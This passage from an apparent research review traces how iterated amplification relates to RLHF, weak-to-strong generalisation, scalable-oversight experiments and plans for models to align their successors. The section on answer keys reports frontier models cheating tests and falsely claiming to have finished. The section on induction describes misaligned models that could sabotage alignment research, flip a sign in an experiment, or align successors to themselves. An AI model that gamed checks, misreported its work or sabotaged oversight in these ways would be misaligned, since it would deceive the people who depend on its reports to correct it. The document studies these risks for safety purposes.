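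Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI rater's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and selected quotations worked best, and brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. This result is more hopeful for keeping people involved than the one for CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic, where people and the AI together had not done better than the AI alone.

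Quotations helped people even on sentences where the AI rater's own verdicts were poor. They are more like the lookups in the 2018 experiments than like X's answers, so a version of amplification that shows H only its assistants' conclusions would lose this advantage.

As people gained practice, the quotations stopped improving their accuracy, and the forms of help that included the AI rater's opinion made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing which help works for which raters. Jain and colleagues also noted that developers increasingly use AI raters like those in Constitutional AI. Their experiment measured the quality of judgements that could serve as a training signal. It used one round of help, without a chain of successively stronger assistants.

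### Larger gaps between judge and model

All these experiments used models that somebody could still check. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates what happens as the model becomes more capable than its overseer. It treats oversight as a game between two players and uses Elo ratings, as in chess, to measure general ability and skill at each game. In this framework, skill at a game rises linearly with general ability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a model is too weak to play properly, and on the upper one, more general ability doesn't improve its play.

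They applied this to *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This is the same chain that amplification's argument by induction depends on, with models as the overseers. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these rates of success:

| Game | Successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
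| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate weakness in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

In chess, a lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten points out of eleven. The success rates for oversight fall further when the overseen systems are stronger still. These rates depend on the games and on the assumed link between general ability and skill at them, so they aren't forecasts for a particular model. Even the highest rate is far below what an inductive argument for safety would need.

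### A model that asks the questions

A user can avoid having to judge a finished product by settling what it should be before the model starts. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried this on website design, where a user may ask for "a recipe-sharing platform" without being able to specify or check one in detail. A model splits the request into a tree of small decisions, such as how to display items on a page. For each decision, the user only has to choose from a list or rank the options, and can answer "don't care" or "don't know". The model revises the rest of the tree after each answer and writes a full list of requirements at the end.

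Zhou and colleagues cited the 2018 amplification paper and the book experiment as inspiration for building up a strong signal from many small judgements. But they reversed the 2018 roles, so that the model (X) asks the subquestions and the human (H) answers them. This arrangement suits questions about what the user wants, because the user is the authority on those. It helps less with questions of fact, such as whether a ridership forecast counts anyone twice.

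They tested the method on 37 websites and scored each list by how many of the intended requirements it met. With GPT-5, the average score was 0.670, compared with 0.503 for an ordinary conversation about the request. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 0.359 to 0.554, the 54 per cent improvement that the paper highlights. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method scored 0.618, only slightly above the 0.597 that a standard coding tool achieved without asking any questions. Most of the users were language models simulating non-experts, and another model did most of the scoring. But in a smaller test with real people, scores also rose as participants answered more questions.

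Zhou and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the questioning model on feedback from users during these exchanges. Their system combines decomposition with learning from feedback, as the book experiment did, but here a model determines how to divide the task. The user sees only the decisions that the model raises, so a requirement it never asks about can still be missed.

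## Using one model to train or supervise the next, 2023–2026

People have likened three recent practices to iterated amplification: training reasoning models on their own successful work, training strong models on labels from weaker ones, and planning to have each aligned model help align its successor. All three can be tested against the 2018 definition, which requires a model X to learn from a team of a human H and several copies of X, without any outside measure of success.

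### Reasoning with an answer key

A *reasoning model* writes out a long series of steps before it answers. To train one on mathematics, developers give it problems whose answers they know and let it write several solutions to each. A program compares the final answers with the known ones, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Developers then repeat the process with the improved model. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) call it a dominant recipe for strong reasoning in language models.

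Suppose the model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of five. If it makes 16 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 0.97.$$

The model performs much better with 16 attempts and an answer key than with one attempt, and training brings its single-attempt performance closer to that level. This is expert iteration, with the answer key in place of the rules of Go.

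Like amplification, training a reasoning model against an answer key alternates between improving on the model's answers and training on the result. A long solution may also split a problem into parts, but nobody has to judge whether the split was sensible, because the final answer can be checked against the key. The method of Christiano and colleagues has no such external objective. The success of reasoning models is good evidence that a model can keep learning from its own longer work when that work is graded reliably.

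Without the key, the loop can go wrong quickly. Suppose the model picks its most common answer instead, and the right answer turns up in 20 per cent of attempts but one particular mistake turns up in 30 per cent. The more attempts the model makes, the more reliably it will pick the mistake, and training on that choice makes the mistake more common still. In amplification, H's way of splitting up questions and combining the replies has to prevent this.

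An automatic check can also measure the wrong thing. Code may pass its tests without doing what the customer wanted. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples.

### When a model marks the answers

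A research plan or a transit review can't be checked against a known correct answer, so developers may have a model grade it, as in Constitutional AI. The training objective then comes from a model instead of an external check, and how the method compares with amplification depends on which model does the grading.

A separate grader that stays fixed does the same job as the reward model in RLHF, with the same risk of overoptimisation. The grader could instead be the current model, given more time than it had to write the answer, or several copies of that model, each checking one part of the answer. Such a grader can improve as the model does. This arrangement has both steps of approval-based amplification, except that H contributes only the grader's instructions.

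That is a large exception. In the 2018 method, H reads the copies' replies, can react when they look odd, and brings value judgements to every answer. A grader with the same weights as X is likely to share X's mistaken beliefs. More computation will help the grader catch an arithmetic slip, which it might not repeat, but won't help much if every copy believes that a ridership forecast counts each passenger once when it actually counts some twice.

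### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, the teacher is worse than the student could be. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it for OpenAI's superalignment programme, which was concerned with aligning models more capable than people. They wanted to know what happens when the overseer can't keep up, and used a weak model to play the human's part:

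1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained the same large model separately on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

Let $w$ be the small model's accuracy, $s$ the accuracy of the large model that learned from it, and $c$ the accuracy of the large model that learned from correct answers. Burns and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

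$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}.$$

If the small model gets 60 per cent right, the large model trained on its labels gets 70 per cent, and the large model trained on correct labels gets 80 per cent, then the large model trained on the small model's labels has recovered half the gap.

Weak-to-strong generalisation works only if the student fails to learn some of its teacher's mistakes, so a student that copied its teacher exactly would score zero. In imitative amplification, exact copying is the goal, because the team is supposed to be better than the student. Burns and colleagues thought a large model could avoid some of its weak teacher's mistakes because it had already learned a lot in pre-training. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked, so training on the labels only needs to bring that knowledge out.

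Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers added a training term that encouraged confident predictions. Results were particularly poor for predicting preferences, which is what a reward model does. They concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

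The best method for chess used a chain of models of increasing size, each trained on labels from the one before. This method is iterated, but it has no amplification step, because each teacher labels examples without help. All of the improvement comes from capabilities the student already had.

The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem. The large models had been trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, and no such text exists for abilities beyond the human level. Future models will also represent human behavior in detail, including mistakes, so they could copy their human overseers' errors more easily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model.

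Burns and colleagues distinguished their approach from amplification and debate, which try to improve the supervision itself. The two could work together, with amplification strengthening the overseer and generalisation covering what the overseer still misses. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak model and to students training too long on its labels, which gives a theoretical reason to improve the overseer. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines several weak models into a better supervisor and reports that their student improves. This is closer to an amplification step, but the weak models aren't copies of the student, and an algorithm merges their predictions word by word without splitting up the question.

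Feng and colleagues found a way for a strong student to learn from a weaker teacher without copying it. They compared a small model before and after reinforcement learning with an answer key. Under the penalised reward used in RLHF, the best policy is $\pi^* \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$, and rearranging gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

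When training with a reward changes a small model's probabilities, the change reflects that reward, and a larger model can train on it. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the small model scored 51.3 per cent after its training, and the larger one started at 56.7. Training the larger model to copy the small one lowered its score to about 50 per cent, whereas training it on the change raised its score to 63.1. The reward originally came from an answer key, so this is an efficient way to reuse expert iteration, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging answers where none existed.

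### Each model as its successor's overseer

OpenAI's August 2022 plan included training models to do alignment research. In 2023, OpenAI made this the central aim of its superalignment programme, hoping to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more capable systems. In August 2026, Anthropic was pursuing the same idea with its own automated alignment researchers.

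Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe such a plan as a chain. Many instances of Agent N work with human researchers on how to align Agent N+1. Together they estimate the probability that N+1 isn't *scheming*, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy N+1, and it joins the team that studies N+2. People hand over more of the research to the agents at each stage.

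A team of people working with several copies of a model closely resembles $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$, but the next model learns different things from the team. In imitative amplification, X gets its abilities by copying the team, so the team is ordinarily more capable than the model it trains. Agent N+1 gets most of its abilities from a larger pre-training run or more reinforcement learning, and the team only tries to make it safe, so N+1 could be more capable than everyone judging it.

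### The argument by induction

Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, set out his worries about future systems in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought current models were well aligned on the whole. But people could still check those models' work by reading it, so he believed developers hadn't yet faced the hard part of overseeing a system smarter than themselves.

A commenter on the post answered him with an argument by induction. He argued that an aligned model N can help align model N+1, which will be less capable than N for most of its training, so developers can give it good values early and keep them in place. His base case was Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model he considered aligned. For the inductive step, he cited the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people answered hard questions with a chatbot's help. He concluded that "the majority of evidence we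 have points to iterated distillation and amplification working".

The commenter was Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher who made the same case on his blog in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

Bowman's experiment can't support the inductive step. The participants questioned an ordinary chatbot that nobody had trained to mislead them, although Garriga-Alonso described the experiment as weak humans and AI systems supervising a stronger, misaligned model. Nobody trained a successor on the results either. One commenter suggested that the people and the chatbot did well together because each was good at different things, an advantage that would disappear once models were better at everything. Another, who had worked on a follow-up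 study, said that participants seemed to rely on the chatbot mainly when they were unsure, and that on the story questions they were better readers than the models of 2022. The first commenter added that amplification would eventually have to work by giving the overseers more computation than the model they oversee, which the experiment barely tested.

The claim that model N+1 starts out less capable than model N is also questionable, because training on values usually comes mostly after pre-training, when N+1 may already know more than N.

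Hubinger agreed that this was the main plan and thought it had a reasonable chance of working. But he objected that AI capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. He also reported that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems.

Whether the gap between successive models is widening depends on how it is measured. If they can handle tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours, the difference in hours grows but the ratio stays at two. One participant argued for using the ratio. Suppose an older model completes half of all one-hour tasks and a newer one completes half of all two-hour tasks. If a two-hour task is split into two one-hour halves, the older model will get both right a quarter of the time, since $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The older model is therefore behind by a constant amount. Hubinger answered that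 such a split isn't always possible, particularly when the task is to oversee a system smarter than the overseer. Christiano and Yudkowsky had disagreed in 2018 about the same question, how far people can divide up hard thinking.

The risk of losing alignment compounds when each model trains or supervises the next. If alignment has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each generation, independently of the others, it has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten generations and about a 50 per cent chance of surviving 34.

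Garriga-Alonso thought developers could tolerate failures, because no single new model could take over and they would learn from each mistake. Hubinger replied that a misaligned model could, without taking over, deliberately do its alignment research badly or align its successor to itself. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* similarly objects that people who don't yet know how to align AI can't trust the alignment research of a system smarter than they are. Garriga-Alonso expected sabotage to show up in a model's written reasoning or in measurements of its internal workings. Hubinger pointed out that a model might ruin an experiment just by flipping a sign, which takes little reasoning to plan.

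### Traits over many generations

The induction also assumes that values stay the same as one model shapes the next. Garriga-Alonso listed this among the assumptions that would count against his view if they proved wrong. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of it in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave a model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained a series of models, each on text its predecessor had written. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

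When every generation started from the same original model and learned by imitation, the trait usually faded or held steady. With enough data, it could persist for 20 generations without growing. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat replies, only 12 of 270 runs showed a clear increase, which the researchers defined as at least 15 points in the fourth generation or later. These increases were fragile, and in one case adding two examples to the 24 that had first instilled the trait made it fade instead of grow. Models whose traits grew also tended to lose coherence, and one eventually answered almost entirely in lucky emojis.

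With preference training, however, traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They always marked the latest model's answer as better than the original model's, and kept training the same model across generations. When each generation started again from the original model, the growth mostly vanished.

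This is fairly reassuring for harmful traits, and it suggests that, as a precaution, developers can limit how long they keep training one model on preferences for its own output. It is less reassuring for the induction, which depends on good values lasting. The researchers didn't test whether honesty or a willingness to accept correction fades in the same way. Their models also stayed at about the same level of ability, whereas the plan requires values to last as ability rises.

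### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, argue that using one model to train or supervise the next could fail even without sabotage. They are concerned with research tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a test of honesty reveals about a model's behaviour after deployment. Agents trained on human approval will make the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. They may also make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers therefore don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under study that it is being tested.

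Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on trying again to correct such errors, as other sciences do, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anybody finds the mistake. They disagree with Garriga-Alonso, who expects the failures to be survivable.

Correct results can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers all find that N+1 looks safe. Each was certain to find this if N+1 is safe and had an even chance of finding it if N+1 is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers bring the probability of scheming down to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, that the theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the papers would have come out favourably whatever N+1 was like. Then

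$$P(\text{scheming}) = \frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10}}{1 + 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10}} \approx 0.09.$$

The risk is about 90 times as high, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share such hidden assumptions.

This is a problem for amplification too. H can ask copies of X about each paper and get ten sound answers, but H still has to work out how the ten depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing schemes have no satisfactory way to do this. Some subquestions will also remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider how often this is true in alignment research an open question. To find out, they suggest giving teams of non-experts and AI agents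 research problems that people solved too recently for the models to have seen the answers, and comparing different ways of organising the teams.

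## Whether they form one research line

People who took part in the same events disagree about how RLHF and amplification are related. Christiano describes RLHF as groundwork for amplification and similar methods. A draft review argues that amplification continues in newer methods under other names, while others treat it as a separate proposal that researchers abandoned. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks RLHF mainly helped companies sell chatbots.

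These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Christiano's is largely about what people intended, the draft review's is about which methods share components, and Habryka's is about what RLHF caused. Someone could accept all three and still doubt that RLHF's success makes amplification any more likely to work.

### Christiano's account and the earlier documents

In his 2023 essay on the impact of RLHF, Christiano says he has thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people, perhaps with AI help, judge its actions by their likely consequences, and to train it to act in ways they judge well. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But he thought many of the remedies, including amplification, would also have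 to learn from expensive judgements. He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this kind of training was impractical for "more boring reasons", so they had little interest in what would go wrong once it worked.

RLHF was meant to remove that objection. Christiano considered using feedback from a program instead of people, which would have been enough to show that a system can learn from a practical number of judgements. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. Someone who mainly wanted a useful product would probably not have considered feedback from a program, so this detail fits the motive Christiano gives, although both come from the same essay.

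The essay appeared two months after ChatGPT, and its author had a reason to stress RLHF's value for safety. His 2014 posts and January 2017 slides support his account of the order of events, since they set out the larger plan before the human feedback experiment. The slides don't present such an experiment as preparation for amplification. But OpenAI connected the two methods when it announced amplification in October 2018, more than four years before the essay.

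Others shared Christiano's plan. He writes that Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 wanting to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, and that Irving started a larger team in 2018 to fine-tune language models. Amodei, who co-wrote the original papers on all three methods, gave a similar account in August 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. He said that in 2018 they had thought human feedback wouldn't quite work and that debate and amplification would take them further, but that the models had then been too weak to hold a debate a person could judge. Amodei used this to argue that safety research needs the most advanced models, a conclusion that favors his own company, which builds them. But Christiano, who had left OpenAI to work on theory, also thought the models had been too small.

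An online reply, apparently by Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching, answers a question about why people who cared about safety worked on RLHF at all. It predates ChatGPT and is probably from mid-2022, since it describes the critique experiments by Saunders and colleagues as recent. Cotra answered that many of these people, including Christiano, agreed that pure human feedback would probably end in AI systems taking over. They still thought it better than training on automatic rewards, such as winning games, and hoping the model would turn out helpful. They also needed human feedback to work well before they could test debate or recursive reward modelling, and they wanted a realistic baseline for judging whether those methods were better.

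The comparison with automatic rewards would have justified RLHF even if nobody had thought of amplification. In her other reasons, Cotra treats RLHF as something to move on from, and she advised safety researchers against spending much more time on refinements such as reducing the number of human labels it needs.

One critic on LessWrong accused OpenAI's RLHF researchers of only claiming to care about alignment while doing prestigious, well-paid work. The critic withdrew the accusation after Christiano described his early conversations with the developers of WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web. They had asked whether the project was too risky, and he believed they would probably have dropped it if the arguments that it was harmful had been more convincing. The critic still thought that RLHF made alignment harder.

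Christiano also writes that debate and recursive reward modelling "build directly on RLHF", and that many complex proposals need the same ingredients, especially a reward learned from an expensive overseer. The 2018 papers on those two methods support this. The claim also fits approval-based amplification, but not the 2018 amplification experiments, which used no learned reward.

### Scaling models up for RLHF

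Amodei made a stronger claim about the connection between safety and scale in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's founders. He called RLHF on language models "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it. If he is right, plans for human feedback helped bring about GPT-2 and GPT-3, as well as the method that later made such models helpful.

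The remark can't be literally true. Another founder immediately added that the team had also worked on scaling to forecast AI trends, so that people would take safety seriously, and Amodei agreed. He had also given Patel a history in which human feedback plays no part. While working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, he noticed that larger networks, more data and longer training kept improving the results. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in one field after another, and he described himself as obsessed with it. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he described two separate beliefs that he and his colleagues had held, one in scaling and the other that models needed something besides scale.

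A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Christiano's 2017 language-model prototype was unpromising, so people who wanted human feedback to work on language had good reason to want better models. Some of their colleagues wanted larger models anyway.

### What counts as amplification

On the web page *ai safety*, Wenner summarises a draft review called *What Happened to Iterated Amplification?* The review began with the question of why so little had appeared on the method since 2018 and 2019. Researchers might have found a serious flaw, stopped needing the method, or continued working on it privately. The draft argues that several of the most notable approaches of 2024 to aligning superhuman systems "fall under the IDA umbrella". The summary doesn't name these approaches, and the claim depends mostly on how broadly IDA is defined.

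LessWrong's page *Iterated Amplification* defines the method very broadly, as building weak aligned systems and then using each one to build a slightly smarter system that is still aligned. This leaves out subquestions, copies and a human overseer. OpenAI's 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher fits this definition almost word for word, but it doesn't fit the 2018 paper's.

Christiano has used the word "amplification" broadly too. In his 2018 exchange with Leike, he wrote that the human "isn't really an essential part", since the process could start from a simple core of reasoning that accepts correction. By that standard, training reasoning models against an answer key counts as amplification, although by the standard of the 2018 paper it doesn't. Two people could therefore agree completely on how a method works and still disagree about whether to call it amplification.

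Others classify the new methods under RLHF instead. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls the AI companies' best guess at a plan "RLHF++" or scalable oversight, and warns that RLHF itself probably won't work on superhuman models because people can't supervise them reliably. Approval-based amplification could fit either label.

A new method may share parts with an old proposal even if its developers didn't take them from there. One commenter gave an example in a discussion of abandoned alignment ideas. Safety researchers had proposed *quantilisers*, which start from a range of behaviour known to be fairly safe and optimise it only to a limited degree. The penalty in RLHF for drifting from the starting model does much the same thing, but the commenter said developers mostly adopted it because the text otherwise became incoherent.

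The commenter pointed out that developers who don't value the penalty as a safety measure may stop using it. They could also train in several stages and measure each stage's drift only from the end of the previous stage. The text would stay readable while the model moved further and further from where it started.

Amplification could lose its safety features in the same way. A company that divides work among copies of a model to get better answers has no particular reason to keep a person in charge of how the work is divided. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the 2018 paper inspired their work. Without such a link, Wenner's argument can establish that methods share parts, but not that one came from the other.

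### A separate proposal, perhaps abandoned

Some people want to keep the names separate. One commenter on a survey of alignment research objected that amplification is a fairly specific proposal, with no human in the loop once there is a weak aligned system to start from, whereas recursive reward modelling keeps a human judge. The commenter used "scalable oversight" for the problem that both methods try to solve. However, this description of amplification leaves out the human, who was central to the 2018 paper.

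Christiano later drew a different distinction. A commenter on his introduction to a series of posts on the method asked, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* A reply, evidently by Christiano and written after March 2021, places recursive reward modelling in a different research paradigm.

Recursive reward modelling and amplification differ partly in when the judging happens. Recursive reward modelling judges results in hindsight. A transit planner trained this way could choose a new line for reasons that no person understands, provided the line turns out to look good. In amplification, the overseer has to recognise a good plan before it is carried out. Judging in hindsight lets a model use more of what it has learned, but a group of weaker systems then has to keep a stronger one in check, and a failure could be catastrophic. Christiano expected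 developers to combine the two methods so that they could also reject dangerous-looking plans in advance.

The remaining difference is how much assurance a researcher wants. Christiano thought it fairly clear that recursive reward modelling would break down in some possible situations, though perhaps only long after AI had transformed the world. He wasn't comfortable relying on that in his own research. He called this a methodological choice and said that most people care more about whether an algorithm works in practice. His two statements about recursive reward modelling are therefore consistent. He told Leike in 2018 that it fitted his framework, based on the parts of the algorithm, and later assigned it to a different paradigm, based on how researchers decide whether to trust it.

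Whether people have abandoned amplification depends on what counts as abandoning it, because Christiano introduced it in November 2018 as "a research program rather than a worked out solution". In the later reply, he still considered it a plausible way to train superhuman systems. *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* attributes a more pessimistic view to BlueDot Impact's AI safety course material and describes Ought as "pretty much inactive".

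In the discussion of dropped ideas, one commenter listed HCH, the imagined tree of humans, as abandoned. Another defended a different proposal, Hubinger's *market making*, in which one model predicts what a person will conclude and a second looks for arguments that would change the prediction. This commenter, probably Hubinger himself, wrote that market making was no more abandoned than amplification or debate, since all such methods are hard to get working.

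Putting amplification level with debate is generous, judging by published experiments. Researchers have tested debate repeatedly, with both people and models as judges. There seems to be no comparable series of tests in which a person chooses the subquestions and a model learns to answer the whole question. Researchers appear to have dropped that procedure, though they still work on using AI to help human judges. Whether they were right to drop it depends on the evidence, and much of the discouraging evidence comes from models of GPT-3's generation or from very short subtasks.

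### Habryka on what ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Habryka's objection is compatible with everything Christiano wrote about his own motives. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Habryka argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models, a point he had been making for two years. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered its only substantial difference from GPT-3.

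Christiano's essay had claimed nearly the opposite, that RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' income and that imitation worked almost as well. In his reply to Habryka, he instead attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk directly to users, making it easy to try, and releasing it when few people realised how far models had come. He thought a chatbot that had only imitated good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have noticed the progress eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

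Habryka was wrong that RLHF was the only large difference, because the underlying model had also improved considerably since GPT-3. A better comparison is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two OpenAI models that apparently shared the newer base. OpenAI had trained only text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which it was modestly better. One user who worked with the models most days had noticed the big improvement earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. But another had got poor results from text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests, and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day of its release.

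But text-davinci-002 had also learned from human judgement, because OpenAI had trained it to imitate the model-written answers that people had rated highest. Comparing the two models therefore measures what the reward model and reinforcement learning added, not what human feedback added. One participant remarked that people were using "RLHF" for both kinds of training. The comparison supports Christiano if the term means only reinforcement learning against a reward model, but it can't test Habryka's claim if the term covers any training on human ratings, since both models had that.

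Microsoft then released a Bing chatbot that users called Sydney, and it behaved aggressively towards some of them. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka relied on this guess to conclude that the next best method after RLHF produces something companies can't sell. Others thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 didn't.

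One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers modestly and does more to prevent bad ones. This would explain why Christiano saw little improvement in ordinary comparisons. It would also favour Habryka on the commercial question, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries a lot about its worst answers. But Sydney is weak evidence for any of this while the account of its training is a guess.

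### Whether RLHF would have come anyway

Christiano said he had never doubted that somebody would develop RLHF. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3, and in Christiano's view would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka said the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He wanted examples of teams with no connection to Christiano's.

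*Deep TAMER* came from a separate line of research, so it is some evidence that the technique would have existed without Christiano. It is much weaker evidence that anyone would have applied the technique to language models by 2022.

One commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, then developing it early did nothing for safety either. Christiano answered that timing matters, and he had told Habryka that doing RLHF earlier was valuable for getting "started on the next thing". But the models were still far too small for the next thing, and Christiano found this the most compelling argument against his work's impact. So although he intended RLHF as a step towards amplification, developing it early may have done very little to advance amplification.

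Other critics argue that RLHF diverts research by hiding the failures that would prompt it, because training rewards anything that keeps bad behaviour out of raters' sight, even by accident. Christiano replied that people can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce for study. For example, researchers can train a model with a weak overseer and have stronger overseers check the results. Wen and colleagues later used RLHF in much this way in their experiment on misled raters, to study the problem that Christiano had meant amplification to solve.

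Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion than it had seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. Ten billion is 2 to 5 per cent of that, which Christiano said he would probably accept. Much of this argument had been about the definition of investment, because Christiano hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was using the word.

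They still disagreed about the consequences. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, very capable AI would arrive one to four weeks later, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly towards the most advanced systems, and he worried about a race between Microsoft and Google. Since he gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, his estimate for RLHF alone comes to at least four to eight weeks. In a footnote added to the essay much later, Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

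Christiano thought there was a better case that safety researchers had done harm by helping to train language models at all, with or without RLHF. But if Amodei is even partly right about why his team scaled those models up, RLHF was one of the reasons safety researchers helped to train them.
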